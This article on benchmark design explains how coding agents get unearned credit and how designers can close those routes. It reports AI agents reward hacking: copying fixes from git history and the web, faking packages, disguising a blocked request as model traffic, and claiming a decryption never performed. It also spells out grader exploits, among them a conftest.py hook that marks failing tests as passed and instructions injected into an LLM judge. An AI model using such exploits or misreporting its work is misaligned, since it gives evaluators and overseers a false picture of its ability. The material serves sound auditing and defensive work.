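A time horizon measures a model's ability by how long tasks take people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR calculates one. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, records how reliably it completes them, and calculates the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A 50% time horizon of ten hours means the model has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

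METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the evaluation environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

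METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, roughly 24 times the first estimate.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the work honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it didn't demonstrate. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. An estimate of 71 hours therefore depends heavily on extrapolation from shorter tasks.

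METR's normal rule seems best if a single number has to describe what the model has shown it can do. But an underestimate may be the more dangerous mistake in a decision about safety, so it makes sense to publish the other figures too. METR reported all three and said it didn't consider any of them robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

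Any such estimate also depends on what the evaluators count as cheating and how accurately they detect it. The SRE-Bench leak would be a borderline case under METR's definition, because listing a file's text broke no rule and people could disagree about whether a leftover name is a bug in the environment. METR believes that the general prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. Two teams could therefore use the same tasks and scoring rule and still get different time horizons because one prohibited cheating more clearly.

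## Searching the shipped files for leaked names

Removing a leaked name before release is much easier than deciding afterwards how to score the runs that used it. The designers know what they are trying to hide, so they can search for it themselves without using an agent.

The designers start by listing every word that would give an answer away. The list includes the grader's labels for everything it checks, the expected answers, function names from the reference solution, and the names of source files. The designers then search every file the agent will receive, including the binary, manuals and sample data. Any hit stops the build until someone removes the word.

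On Linux this takes a few lines. Here the words are in `forbidden.txt` and the agent's files are in a folder called `shipped`:

```sh
find shipped -type f > files.txt
if grep -i -F -f forbidden.txt files.txt; then exit 1; fi
while read -r f; do
  for enc in S l b L B; do
    if strings -a -e $enc "$f" | grep -i -F -f forbidden.txt; then
      echo "leak in $f"; exit 1
    fi
  done
done < files.txt
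```

The second line checks the file names. The loop then lists the readable text in each file with `strings`, looks for forbidden words with `grep`, and stops the build if it finds one. Both searches ignore case.

Some installations of `strings` list only text from the parts of a file that hold the program's data, according to GNU's manual page, *strings(1)*. That would miss the symbol table, so the search uses `-a` to read the whole file. By default, `strings` also recognises only text stored as one byte per character, so the inner loop adds the formats that use two or four.

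A script like this can fail silently. If `forbidden.txt` is empty or missing, `grep` finds nothing and every build passes. The designers should occasionally plant a forbidden word in a test build and confirm that the script rejects the build.

SRE-Bench protects its games with a search of this kind. Spence and colleagues sensibly don't publish the list of forbidden names, so nobody outside the team can judge how complete it is.

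The team's checks on the file-format programs have to keep out unpacking code, which is harder to search for than a word. Scanning a program's symbols helps little with a stripped C program, which has few symbols left, and it misses an unpacking function whose name doesn't reveal its purpose. The other check uses the import graph, a map of which parts of the source code use which others. It can find such a function whatever its name, as long as the function is in a separate part of the source code.

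### Where names survive stripping

The standard Linux command for stripping binaries, GNU `strip`, removes all symbols by default (*strip(1)*). With `--strip-debug`, it removes only debugging symbols, so ordinary function names stay. Even the default leaves in the text that the program uses when it runs, and compilers put more names into that text than many programmers realise.

| Where the name survives | Why the program contains it | What removes it |
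|---|---|---|
| String literals and log messages | The program prints the text, compares it or passes it to a function | Delete the text or replace it with a number |
| Assertions in C and C++ | A failed check prints its own source code | Compile with `-DNDEBUG` |
| Source paths in C and C++ | Error messages include the file's location | `-fmacro-prefix-map` for the folders, renaming for the file |
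| Exported symbols | Other components look up functions by name | Compile with `-fvisibility=hidden` |
| C++ type information | The program identifies an object's class while running | `-fno-rtti`, or rename the class |
| Go's function table | Go uses it to report where a crash happened | Rename the function; `-trimpath` removes local folders |
| Go type names | The program can look up a value's type while running | Rename the type and its fields |
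| Rust panic locations | A crash message gives the file, line and column | `--remap-path-prefix` for the folders, renaming for the file |

An assertion is a check that a programmer adds to catch bugs, such as "this number should never be negative". According to Linux man-pages' *assert(3)*, the message that appears when one fails includes the file name, the function name, the line number and the text of the condition. A single forgotten assertion can therefore leak a function name and several variable names.

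Compiling with `-DNDEBUG` removes the assertions, but if one of them also changes the program's state, the program will behave differently without it. This is a danger in a game whose grader replays a list of moves, so the designers should rerun the reference solution after changing this setting.

Source paths often come from assertions too. In a proposed change to Arch Linux's packaging tools, Xiretza explains that build systems such as CMake give the compiler the full path of each source file, which then ends up in the binary. GCC's *Options Controlling the Preprocessor* describes a setting that replaces the beginning of the path. This setting can hide `/home/maria/benchmark/`, but if the designers replace only that part, `events/lantern_feast.c` remains in the binary.

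The setting works by matching text, so it has no effect on source files stored outside the chosen folder, according to *Build*, a note on a change to Trusted Firmware's build files. The setting doesn't change the paths in debugging information either.

Exported symbols are the names that a library makes available to other programs. Intel's *Developer Guide and Reference* explains that a hidden symbol can't be seen from outside its library, so a designer can hide everything by default and export only what other components need. The compiler has to apply this default when it compiles each source file. In *Linker exposing private symbols*, a discussion on the Binutils mailing list, a programmer expected the setting to work when the compiled files were linked, and another replied that it does nothing at that stage. Code compiled earlier without the setting can therefore still export its names.

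Microchip's *Rtti Option* states that C++ exception handling (the language's way of reporting errors) generates type information as needed, even with `-fno-rtti`. If the program reports an error using a class called `LanternFeastError`, that name will probably remain in the shipped file. `-fno-rtti` also disables some language features, so renaming the class is usually simpler and safer.

Stripped Go programs keep more names than stripped C programs. Stripping removes the symbol table but leaves the function table, which the program needs while running and which contains the names of functions and their source files. Rust's crash messages don't normally include function names, but many Rust programmers add `#[derive(Debug)]` to print values while debugging, and this can put the names of types and their fields into the binary as ordinary text.

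These differences affect SRE-Bench, whose games exist in C, C++, Rust and Go. If every version of a game had a function named after a hidden behaviour, searching the stripped binaries would probably find that name in Go but not in C. The differences may also affect Spence and colleagues' finding that stripping hurts weaker models, because stripping removes less from a Go program unless the team also renamed its functions. They report the effect of stripping by model but not by language.

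### One game in four builds

The following example is constructed. It returns to the made-up game with the lantern feast, and gives the function that checks for the event a revealing name:

```c
void check_lantern_feast(int floor, int torches, int turns) {
    if (floor == 7 && torches == 0 && turns % 13 == 0)
        start_event("hidden_lantern_feast");
}
```

Suppose the designers compile the game for Linux in four ways, without debugging information, and search each binary for "lantern".

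| Build | What the search finds |
|---|---|
| With symbols | `check_lantern_feast` and `hidden_lantern_feast` |
| Stripped | `hidden_lantern_feast` |
| Stripped, with the text replaced by the number 4 | Nothing |
| Stripped, with the text encoded and decoded at run time | Nothing |

The third build is the best repair. The grader can keep a private table that lists event 4 as the lantern feast, so the binary doesn't have to contain the name. The agent still has the same code to study, so an honest solution works as before. If the designers also ship a version with symbols, they still have to rename `check_lantern_feast`.

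The fourth build passes the same check but is weaker. It encodes the text by combining each byte with the number 90 using XOR, a simple reversible operation. The name no longer appears in the output of `strings`, but `23>>?4`, `6;4.?(4` and `<?;).` appear in its place, which are the encoded forms of "hidden", "lantern" and "feast". There are only 255 possible keys, so an agent that suspects an encoding can try them all in an instant. The designers' script should probably try them all too.

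An optimising compiler can also undo a simple encoding. If it can work out the decoded text at compile time, it may store the plain text in the binary and drop the decoding step. The binary would then leak the name even though the source code looked safe, which is a good reason to search the binary as well as the source.

### Why very short words cause false alarms

A forbidden word can appear in a file by chance, and shorter words are much more likely to. A byte has 256 possible values, so a word of *k* bytes should appear about *N*/256^*k* times in a file of *N* random bytes. For 5 million bytes, that is about 0.3 times for a 3-byte word and 0.001 times for a 4-byte word.

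The difference matters when there are many files. If each of the 262 binaries in SRE-Bench consisted of 5 million random bytes, searching for one 3-byte word would produce about 78 false alarms across all of them, and searching for one 4-byte word would produce 0.3. Ignoring case raises the expected number per file to about 2.4 for three letters and 0.02 for four, because each letter can then match in either of two forms.

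This is a practical problem for a benchmark like SRE-Bench. Spence and colleagues also call the hidden behaviours Easter eggs, and the program that checks them is the "egg verifier", so "egg" would be an obvious word to forbid. But if chance matches make the build fail several times a day, someone will soon be tempted to switch the check off. Searching for `egg_` and `_egg` instead would keep most of the benefit and almost eliminate chance matches. It would miss `eggCount`, though, so the list should include the spellings the programmers use.

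The calculation assumes random bytes, so it fits encrypted and compressed data best. Machine code is full of repeated patterns, and a game contains a lot of ordinary English. In those parts of the files, a false alarm is more likely to come from the game using a listed word in its ordinary sense than from a chance match, for example if an innkeeper offers the player a feast. The designers should then approve that one sentence as an exception and keep the word on the list.

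`strings` can also miss leaked names. By default it skips any run of text shorter than four characters, so it would never list the label `egg` on its own. Lowering the limit with `-n 3` fixes this but brings back the false alarms.

### What a text search misses

A search finds a name only if it looks for the same bytes the file stores. GCC, for instance, stores C's "wide" text using two or four bytes per character, depending on the system. A plain search for "lantern" will miss the word in this form because null bytes separate the letters. The script above handles this case, but it can't find a name inside a compressed archive or a compressed section of the binary until someone decompresses the data.

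Encryption also hides leaked names from a search. Half of SRE-Bench's Linux builds are protected, and searching a protected file would find nothing even if the original program were full of leaked names. The designers need to search the program before they protect it.

An agent can often get at the unencrypted version by running the program. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 24 reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking contests. Two of the puzzles used packed code, which unpacks itself only when it runs. The agents let it unpack and then copied it from memory. They solved one of these puzzles in every set-up the team tried, taking 32 to 46 minutes, but never solved the other. An agent still has to understand the code it extracts, but it can use a leaked name without understanding much code.

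SRE-Bench's strongest protections make copying the program from memory harder by decrypting only a few parts at a time and re-encrypting them when idle. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst who keeps reading memory over a long run can still recover nearly everything. Designers can do a similar test by running the reference solution, saving the program's memory at intervals and searching it for the forbidden words.

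The list may be incomplete. Somebody who forbids "lantern" and "feast" may not think of "banquet", which another programmer used in a log message. Numbers can also reveal an answer, as in CREBench's encryption programs, or mislead. In one puzzle used by Nishizaka and colleagues, the code followed an encryption method called XTEA but contained numbers associated with two related methods. Several runs wrongly concluded that the code used one of those methods and worked from that assumption.

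A script can search for a large, unusual number if the designers list it in the byte order that the processor uses. Searching for small numbers is little help because they often appear by chance. The lantern feast depends on 7 and 13, and each would appear about 20,000 times in 5 million random bytes.

The search also needs to account for versions of the same program written in different languages. A C programmer might write `hidden_lantern_feast` where a Go programmer would write `HiddenLanternFeast`, and a search for the full C name would miss the Go one even if it ignored case. Go and Rust also store pieces of text without a marker between them, so `strings` may list several messages as one long line, which a search for part of a line can still match but a search for an exact line can't. In any of these languages, an optimising compiler may turn a comparison with a short word into a comparison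 of numbers, which scatters the letters among the machine instructions.

Even text that contains no secret can lead an agent to the right place. In one configuration of SRE-Bench, this happened with notices asking AI agents to decline the work. The team displayed the notices in several ways so that an agent would see one whether it read the file, inspected the program's memory, traced its execution or recorded its network traffic. Checking the text against a list of forbidden words would not have flagged the notices, because the clue was the act of displaying them.

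An ordinary log message could do the same. If "event started" appears in only one part of the game, an agent that searches for it will find code close to the hidden events. A word list can't catch this, because the problem is where the program uses the text. The designers would have to trace each remaining message to the code that uses it and check whether that code is part of an answer. This is a lot of work for a large program, so it makes sense to start from the code for each hidden behaviour and check only the text nearby.

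### How far encoding helps

Some text has to stay in the shipped files because the program displays it, so the obvious defence is to encode it. In 2026, Quarkslab, a security company that designs software protection, tested how well this works against agents. It gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a series of binaries and asked it to recover the hidden text. The agent ran on Opus 4.6 in most sessions and on Opus 5 in the later ones.

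The simplest program contained three plain messages, which Quarkslab then obscured in various ways. A harder program held six pieces of text, each encrypted with AES-256, a strong standard method, and displayed a piece only when the user supplied the right identifier. Both programs were built for a different type of processor than the test machine's, so the agent couldn't simply run them.

Strong encryption didn't help much, because each program had to work without a server and therefore contained everything needed to decrypt its own text. The agent usually found the encrypted data, located the code that decoded it, copied that code into a Python script and ran it. If the code was too tangled to copy, the agent ran it in an emulator. The agent didn't need to undo the obfuscation, and Quarkslab never saw it do so.

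In one session on the simplest program, each character of the text came from a formula with five tables of numbers and an extra variable. The agent checked and found that the variable didn't affect the result, so it could calculate the text directly and ignore the rest of the program.

In Quarkslab's tests, recovering text from protected code took about 45 minutes on average. Public runs on SRE-Bench can last up to six hours, so an agent that looked for an encoded name would have plenty of time to recover it. But Quarkslab told its agent that there was hidden text to find, while an agent exploring a game would first have to decide that some unexplained data was worth decoding.

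That is less reassuring if the designers encode all of a program's text in the same way, as the SRE-Bench team appears to do in its games. An agent has good reason to decode the ordinary messages, and it can then read everything else encoded that way. The designers should therefore search the text for the forbidden words before encoding it.

The average of 45 minutes is only a rough guide, because Quarkslab describes the tests as exploratory and doesn't report how often the agent succeeded on each build. The agent also took some answers from outside the binary. One workspace still contained the list of hidden text used to create the challenge, and the agent copied it and then described a decryption it had never carried out. In other sessions it reused an answer from an earlier, similar challenge. Quarkslab doesn't say whether the average includes these runs. If it does, honest recovery took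 longer than 45 minutes on average. Newer models may well be faster.

A revealing name can also waste an agent's time. One of Quarkslab's file names contained `sh2`, which stood for "string hider, version 2". The agent took it for the SH-2, a processor from the 1990s, and spent part of the session looking for a way to decode its instructions. SRE-Bench's protection software is designed to mislead analysts by giving some of the remaining text a plausible but false meaning.

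False names may be fair in a test of protected software, since real developers use them too. But they are a poor way to repair a leak, because an agent that fails may have understood the code and trusted a false name. Quarkslab advises making decryption depend on signs that the program is running normally, and returning a believable wrong answer under an emulator or debugger. That could also defeat an honest agent that uses those tools to study the program, and it takes a lot of effort to protect an internal label that the designers could delete.

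## Checking the other routes to unearned credit

Agents can get answers in ways that don't involve a leaked name, and searching the shipped files for forbidden words will miss most of these. Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying faults into eight classes. They use the classes to guide BenchJack, a tool that has a coding agent attack a benchmark, and to build a checklist that people can work through by hand.

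The classes overlap, so they work best as a list of places to look. For example, Wang and colleagues classify one SWE-bench exploit as poor isolation in one place and as trust in output the agent controls in another, and both labels fit.

### Answers and access the agent shouldn't have

The shortcut most similar to a leaked name is an answer shipped with the test. One application in NetArena, a benchmark about managing computer networks, has all of its 5,000 questions and answers in a public file on GitHub. An agent that can read the file only has to look up its question and copy the answer. The designers can catch this by searching for the reference answers in everything the agent can open, including the web if the agent has access.

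Benchmark designers often leave the answer in the container without knowing it. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes a model that was asked to write missing code and instead copied it from `build/lib`, a leftover build folder. On another benchmark, the model found the code in a parallel source folder. The team removed the build output, the duplicate folders and the installed copies of each project. Designers need to search the whole container for distinctive lines of the reference solution, because an installed copy may be far from the project folder.

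Excessive permissions are a separate class of problem, but they can also expose answers. *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark built on real code repositories, gave its agents a GitHub access token during development. The token also gave access to the private repository that held every question and reference answer, and in a few runs agents took the answers from it. A token limited to the repositories the agents needed would have prevented this.

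Wang and colleagues give a more dangerous example from AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks. Its database tasks run in a container with full administrator rights and a direct connection to Docker, the software that runs containers on the host machine. An agent that manages to run its own code there can take over the host. The tasks need neither, so the check is to list the container's permissions and remove any that no task requires.

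### Graders the agent can change

A grader is poorly isolated if an agent can affect it through anything besides the submission. SWE-Bench Pro's original grader ran in the container that the agent had just used, and it restored the test files but not the programs that run them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the benchmark from Scale AI and Reflection AI, describes a scripted agent that replaces `python3` with a script that prints "PASSED". The agent gets full credit without editing any of the project's code. The repaired version saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the container, and runs the tests there. If the grade differs from the one in the agent's container, something outside the patch affected the result.

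Some ordinary agents used the same gap. When the network was closed and they couldn't download a Go package, they made a fake one outside the patch. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks. All the fakes passed in the agent's own container and failed in the clean one. Some of these agents may only have wanted a stand-in to make the code compile, but they would still have received credit for work that doesn't run anywhere else.

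A similar fault is trusting output the agent controls. FrontierSWE's grader ends by writing the score to a file in a folder where the agent can also write. An agent can put a perfect score there before grading begins, and if the grader crashes before writing its own score, the benchmark reads the agent's file. The designers can test for this by planting a perfect score themselves and deliberately crashing the grader.

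A grader may run code that the agent supplies. In AgentBench's database tasks, answers should be lists, and the grader runs any answer that starts and ends with square brackets through `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. The agent can therefore submit code that replaces the grader's comparison function with one that always reports a match, so that every later answer is marked correct. Putting the agent in a separate container doesn't prevent this, because the submitted code runs on the grader's side. Designers can search the grader's source for `eval` and `exec` and replace them with a parser that only reads data.

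### Nine lines that pass the tests

The SWE-bench exploit with two labels uses pytest, a common program for running Python tests. When pytest starts, it automatically loads any file called `conftest.py` in the project's top folder. Programmers use this file to prepare test data or change how pytest reports results. It can contain hooks, which are functions that pytest calls at fixed points in a run. Wang and colleagues wrote a nine-line version that works as follows:

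1. The agent leaves the bug alone and submits a patch that adds `conftest.py`.
2. The grader applies the patch and restores the files listed in the official test patch. The new file isn't on that list, so it stays.
3. The grader starts the hidden tests, and pytest loads the agent's file.
4. After each test, the agent's hook changes the recorded result to "passed" and deletes the error message.
5. The grader reads the results and gives full credit.

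This exploit passes almost every task in SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues built it by hand, so it shows a weakness in the grader but isn't evidence that agents were using the exploit.

A clean container stops the fake `python3` but not this exploit, because `conftest.py` is part of the patch that the grader carries over. The grader could discard any `conftest.py` the agent adds, but honest agents sometimes have a reason to change that file. Discarding it also wouldn't be enough, because the tests have to load the agent's code, which can interfere with pytest too. To find weaknesses like this, an auditor can go through everything the grader reads and ask what would happen if the agent had written it.

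### Graders that accept the wrong answer

In the other three classes, an agent can pass the grader without touching it. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has two of these faults. Many of its tasks only check whether the agent's answer contains the expected word or number. One answer that lists every whole number from 0 to 999, followed by "yes", "no", "true", "false" and "n/a", passes every such task whose expected answer is on the list. Designers can catch weak text matching by testing the grader on answers that should fail.

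Other WebArena tasks use a language model as a judge. The benchmark pastes the agent's answer into the judge's instructions without marking where it begins or ends, so an agent can use its answer to tell the judge that the rubric requires a verdict of "correct". To check for this, designers can submit wrong answers with such claims and see whether any pass. Wang and colleagues recommend marking the agent's text clearly, removing anything in it that looks like an instruction, and comparing the judge's verdict with fixed rules where possible. Comparing with fixed rules is probably the most reliable of these, since a judge may follow an instruction even inside clear markers.

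MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions as tasks, has a gap in its scoring logic. If an error occurs while its grader calculates a score, the grader records no score, and later code doesn't treat a missing score as a failure. An agent can cause this error by submitting a file in the right format with invalid values. The run then avoids being counted as a failure, though the example doesn't show that it would win a medal. Testing the grader with such a file would expose the gap, but an empty file might not, because it would probably fail the earlier format check.

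### The 30-question checklist

Wang and colleagues turned the eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no items in seven categories. They want designers to use it while building a benchmark and afterwards. They phrase most items as instructions, and the table rewords one from each category as a question.

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Does the grader run outside the agent's container? |
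| Input handling | 4 | Does the grader check each submission against an expected format? |
| Model judges | 5 | Does the judge assess specific claims or actions instead of the whole record? |
| Scoring | 5 | Do failed and crashed tasks still count in the total? |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Does an agent that returns nothing score zero on every task? |
| Permissions | 5 | Can the agent reach only the internet hosts that the task needs? |
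| Adversarial testing | 2 | Has someone attacked the whole process, from set-up to scoring? |

Some of these questions take very little time to answer. For example, running an agent that returns nothing would have exposed the τ-bench tasks that such an agent passes.

The number of "yes" answers isn't a useful score, though, because one flaw in isolation can undermine every task, while a weak text match may affect only a few. A designer can also answer "yes" in good faith and be wrong. For example, one item forbids putting reference answers or grading criteria in the agent's files. The SRE-Bench team could have answered "yes" to it while the leaked name was in the binary, because nobody had put the name there as an answer. The checklist has no question about readable text in compiled programs, so finding that leak would have depended on the two questions about adversarial testing.

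### How SWE-bench shipped its own answers

The same item could have misled SWE-bench's designers. To make a task, they download a project's git repository and reset it to just before a bug was fixed. The fix is then gone from the project's files but is still in the repository.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains why resetting a git project to an earlier version doesn't remove the later ones. Git stores every version as a set of objects, each identified by a hash of its content. A branch or tag is just a named pointer to one of these versions. Resetting the project moves a pointer and deleting a branch removes one, but neither deletes the later objects. They stay until git's clean-up deletes them, and by default the clean-up keeps recent objects and anything in the reflog, git's record of where its pointers used to be.

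A report to SWE-bench's maintainers in September 2025 described how agents could reach these later versions. This takes very little skill. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent repairing a security fault in a Go package with access to the project's full history. Before editing anything, the agent searched the history for the bug report's number and opened the version that fixed the bug. IQuest-Coder-V1 copied answers from the history in the same way. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) also found models copying human fixes from the history on SWE-bench Verified.

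SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their containers, but the leak remained in related benchmarks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that SWE-Bench Pro's containers still have the leak, although SWE-bench Verified's are now clean. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the code for building SWE-bench Multilingual cleaned the history only in Python projects. In projects in other languages, it removed the link to the online repository but left the local history intact.

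Evaluators have addressed leaks through git history in three ways. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that, in its own runs, it deletes all history after the bug report. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* replaces the whole history with a single version. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans the commands `git log` and `git show`. For agents whose settings can't enforce the ban, it counts any otherwise successful run that used them as a failure.

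The ban seems the weakest of the three. It penalises an agent that reads old changes to understand the code, as programmers often do. Other git commands can also read the same objects. Keeping a single version is the safest, but it removes the earlier history. Deleting only the later history changes the task least, though it is easier to get wrong.

Whichever they choose, designers can check the result directly, because they know which version contains the fix. They can list its hash in `fix_hashes.txt`, together with the hashes of the files it changed, and run this in the agent's copy of the repository:

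```sh
while read -r h; do
  if git cat-file -e "$h" 2>/dev/null; then
    echo "leak: $h"; exit 1
  fi
done < fix_hashes.txt
```

The command `git cat-file -e` succeeds if the object exists, even if no branch or tag leads to it. Including the file hashes helps because the project may have copied the fix to another branch. The version there has a different hash, but the repaired file may be identical. As with the word search, the designers need to test this script occasionally, which they can do by adding the hash of the starting version.

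### How much of the score comes from copying?

In 2026 Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, measured what these routes contributed to current scores. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an auditing model read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max, without knowing which had passed. The auditor found that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts. Across all 731 attempts, the agent found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the git history in 9%.

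Cursor then replaced each project's history with a single version and blocked internet access except to sites that distribute software packages. It reran the models on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Benchmark | Model | Routes open | Routes closed | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
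| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of Opus 4.8's score, or about 55 of its 87.1 points, but closing the routes lowered the score by only 14.1 points. The model could probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues found something similar when a frontier model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two thirds.

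Copying still distorts comparisons, because models do it to different degrees. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max led Opus 4.6 Max by about 15 points with the routes open and by 6 with them closed. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, ranked ninth of the 18 model settings in Jain's list with the routes open and last with them closed.

Cursor benefits if readers distrust public benchmarks, since Jain says the company prefers ones built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But the model Cursor sells had the largest fall on SWE-Bench Pro. A more serious problem is that Jain gives no figures for the auditing model's accuracy. The falls in score don't depend on the auditor, but they combine the effects of both closures and may partly reflect the loss of honest work that needed the internet.

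Other teams' results show that the drop in score depends heavily on the set-up. When Cursor closed both routes, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed only the later history, and the same model fell from 57.45% to 50.58%. *Claw-SWE-Bench* also cleaned only the history, on SWE-bench Multilingual, and Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, more than it lost at any effort setting in Cursor's tests with both routes closed. Jain notes that prompts affect the size of the gap, and that agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. A drop measured for one model in one set-up therefore can't be subtracted from another team's score.

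The largest reported effect comes from SWE-Bench Pro Verified (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026), another repaired version of the benchmark, which blocks code-hosting sites and hides leftover test files. According to Dan and colleagues, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, its score fell by about 23 percentage points.

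The strongest recent models may need these routes less. Anthropic's Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 with later repository history removed and internet access blocked. This score isn't comparable with older ones because Dan and colleagues had repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, many of which rejected correct work. Solutions to the tasks were also public before developers trained the models, so the models may have memorized some of them.

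### Poolside's three layers

Poolside, which sells coding models and agents, found the history leak while training its Laguna M.1 model. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the team suspected reward hacking and soon found the agent reading fixes in the git history.

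The team removed the later history, but its agents then looked for the projects on GitHub. In one run, an agent tried to download all of Django to search for the change it had to make. After Poolside blocked GitHub, agents turned to web archives, a rival code-hosting site and package registries (sites programmers install software from). One tried to download a released version of Astropy, an astronomy package, to read the function it was supposed to repair.

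Both of those download attempts failed, and Adams and colleagues say that some of the others did too. They don't report how much each layer added to the score. Their account is good evidence that agents keep looking for shortcuts after the first fix, but it doesn't show that the deeper layers matter as much as the history did.

Cursor's defence has a gap. Cursor left package registries open so that agents could install what they needed, but a registry may also offer a later release of the project under test, with the bug already fixed. Jain calls this control "best-effort", which seems fair. Designers could narrow the gap by blocking only the project's own package.

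Poolside also told the agent not to copy solutions from the web or from other parts of the git project. This reduced the model's reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Adams and colleagues argue that the instruction is still useful, because an agent that ignores it can't be excused by unclear rules.

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four of its agentic benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0) were vulnerable to some degree, through leaked history or web searches. The company removed the history from the affected containers and used the patched versions for all its reported scores. Laguna M.1 scored 49.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, well below the suspicious 64%, but the two figures come from different stages of training, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the leak.

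Poolside then checked its runs with a judging model and by hand, and found no significant reward hacking. The judging model checks for strategies the company already knew about, so it could miss new ones. Poolside took most of the scores it reports for other models from their developers' announcements. Some of those developers may have used unpatched containers, which would make the comparison unfair to Poolside's models.

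### What closing the internet changes

Adams and colleagues conclude that benchmark design alone can't stop these hacks while the agent has network access. The obvious response is to remove that access, which also changes what the agent has to do.

Without web access, some tasks become impossible. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to download a video of a game from YouTube and extract the moves. Other tasks become needlessly harder. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* acknowledges that some bug reports link to pages or images the agent can't see, and accepts this limitation to prevent leaks.

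Even where the task remains possible, it is less like real work, because programmers routinely search the web for solutions to similar problems and adapt them. In another Terminal-Bench task, Poolside's agent had to reproduce a program that draws a scene by tracing rays of light. The agent found a well-known small program of the same type on its author's website and used it as a guide. Adams and colleagues don't think this can be dismissed as cheating, since the program was similar to the one required but wasn't the solution.

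Poolside's more practical objection to blocking GitHub was that the software for setting up and grading tasks also needed it. Dan and colleagues avoid this problem by opening the network during set-up, blocking everything except the connection to the language model while the agent works, and reopening the network for grading. This works for bug fixes, but not for tasks in which the agent itself needs the web.

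The block has to be outside the agent's control. Disabling its web-search tool isn't enough, because many agents work through a command line. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, points out that these agents have unrestricted access to shell commands. *Arctic-SWE* warns that an agent can see and remove proxy settings stored in its own environment, so the network must block the connection. In one of Dan and colleagues' runs, Gemini disguised a request for a Go package as traffic to its language model, and the network blocked it.

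A designer who wants to test how well agents use the web can leave web access on and write tasks whose answers aren't online. Jain recommends this approach, which also removes the history leak because a new task has no public fix to find. But writing new tasks takes a lot of work. SRE-Bench's experts had to write every program themselves, whereas SWE-bench could take its problems, solutions and tests from programmers' existing work.

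## Running the adversarial audit and judging what it finds

Word searches and checklists catch only the faults that designers think to look for. In an adversarial audit, agents attack the benchmark to find others. The result depends heavily on the attacker's model, instructions and access, so a claim such as "16% of tasks are hackable" means little without those details.

### Choosing the attacker

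The choice of attacking model can more than double the hack rate an audit finds. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had two Anthropic models attack the same 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the same prompt. On 11 tasks (22.4%), Sonnet 4 produced a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix. The newer Sonnet 5.5 did so on 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%. Rajan concludes that anyone who publishes such a rate should name the attacking model, since the rate depends on the model as well as the tests.

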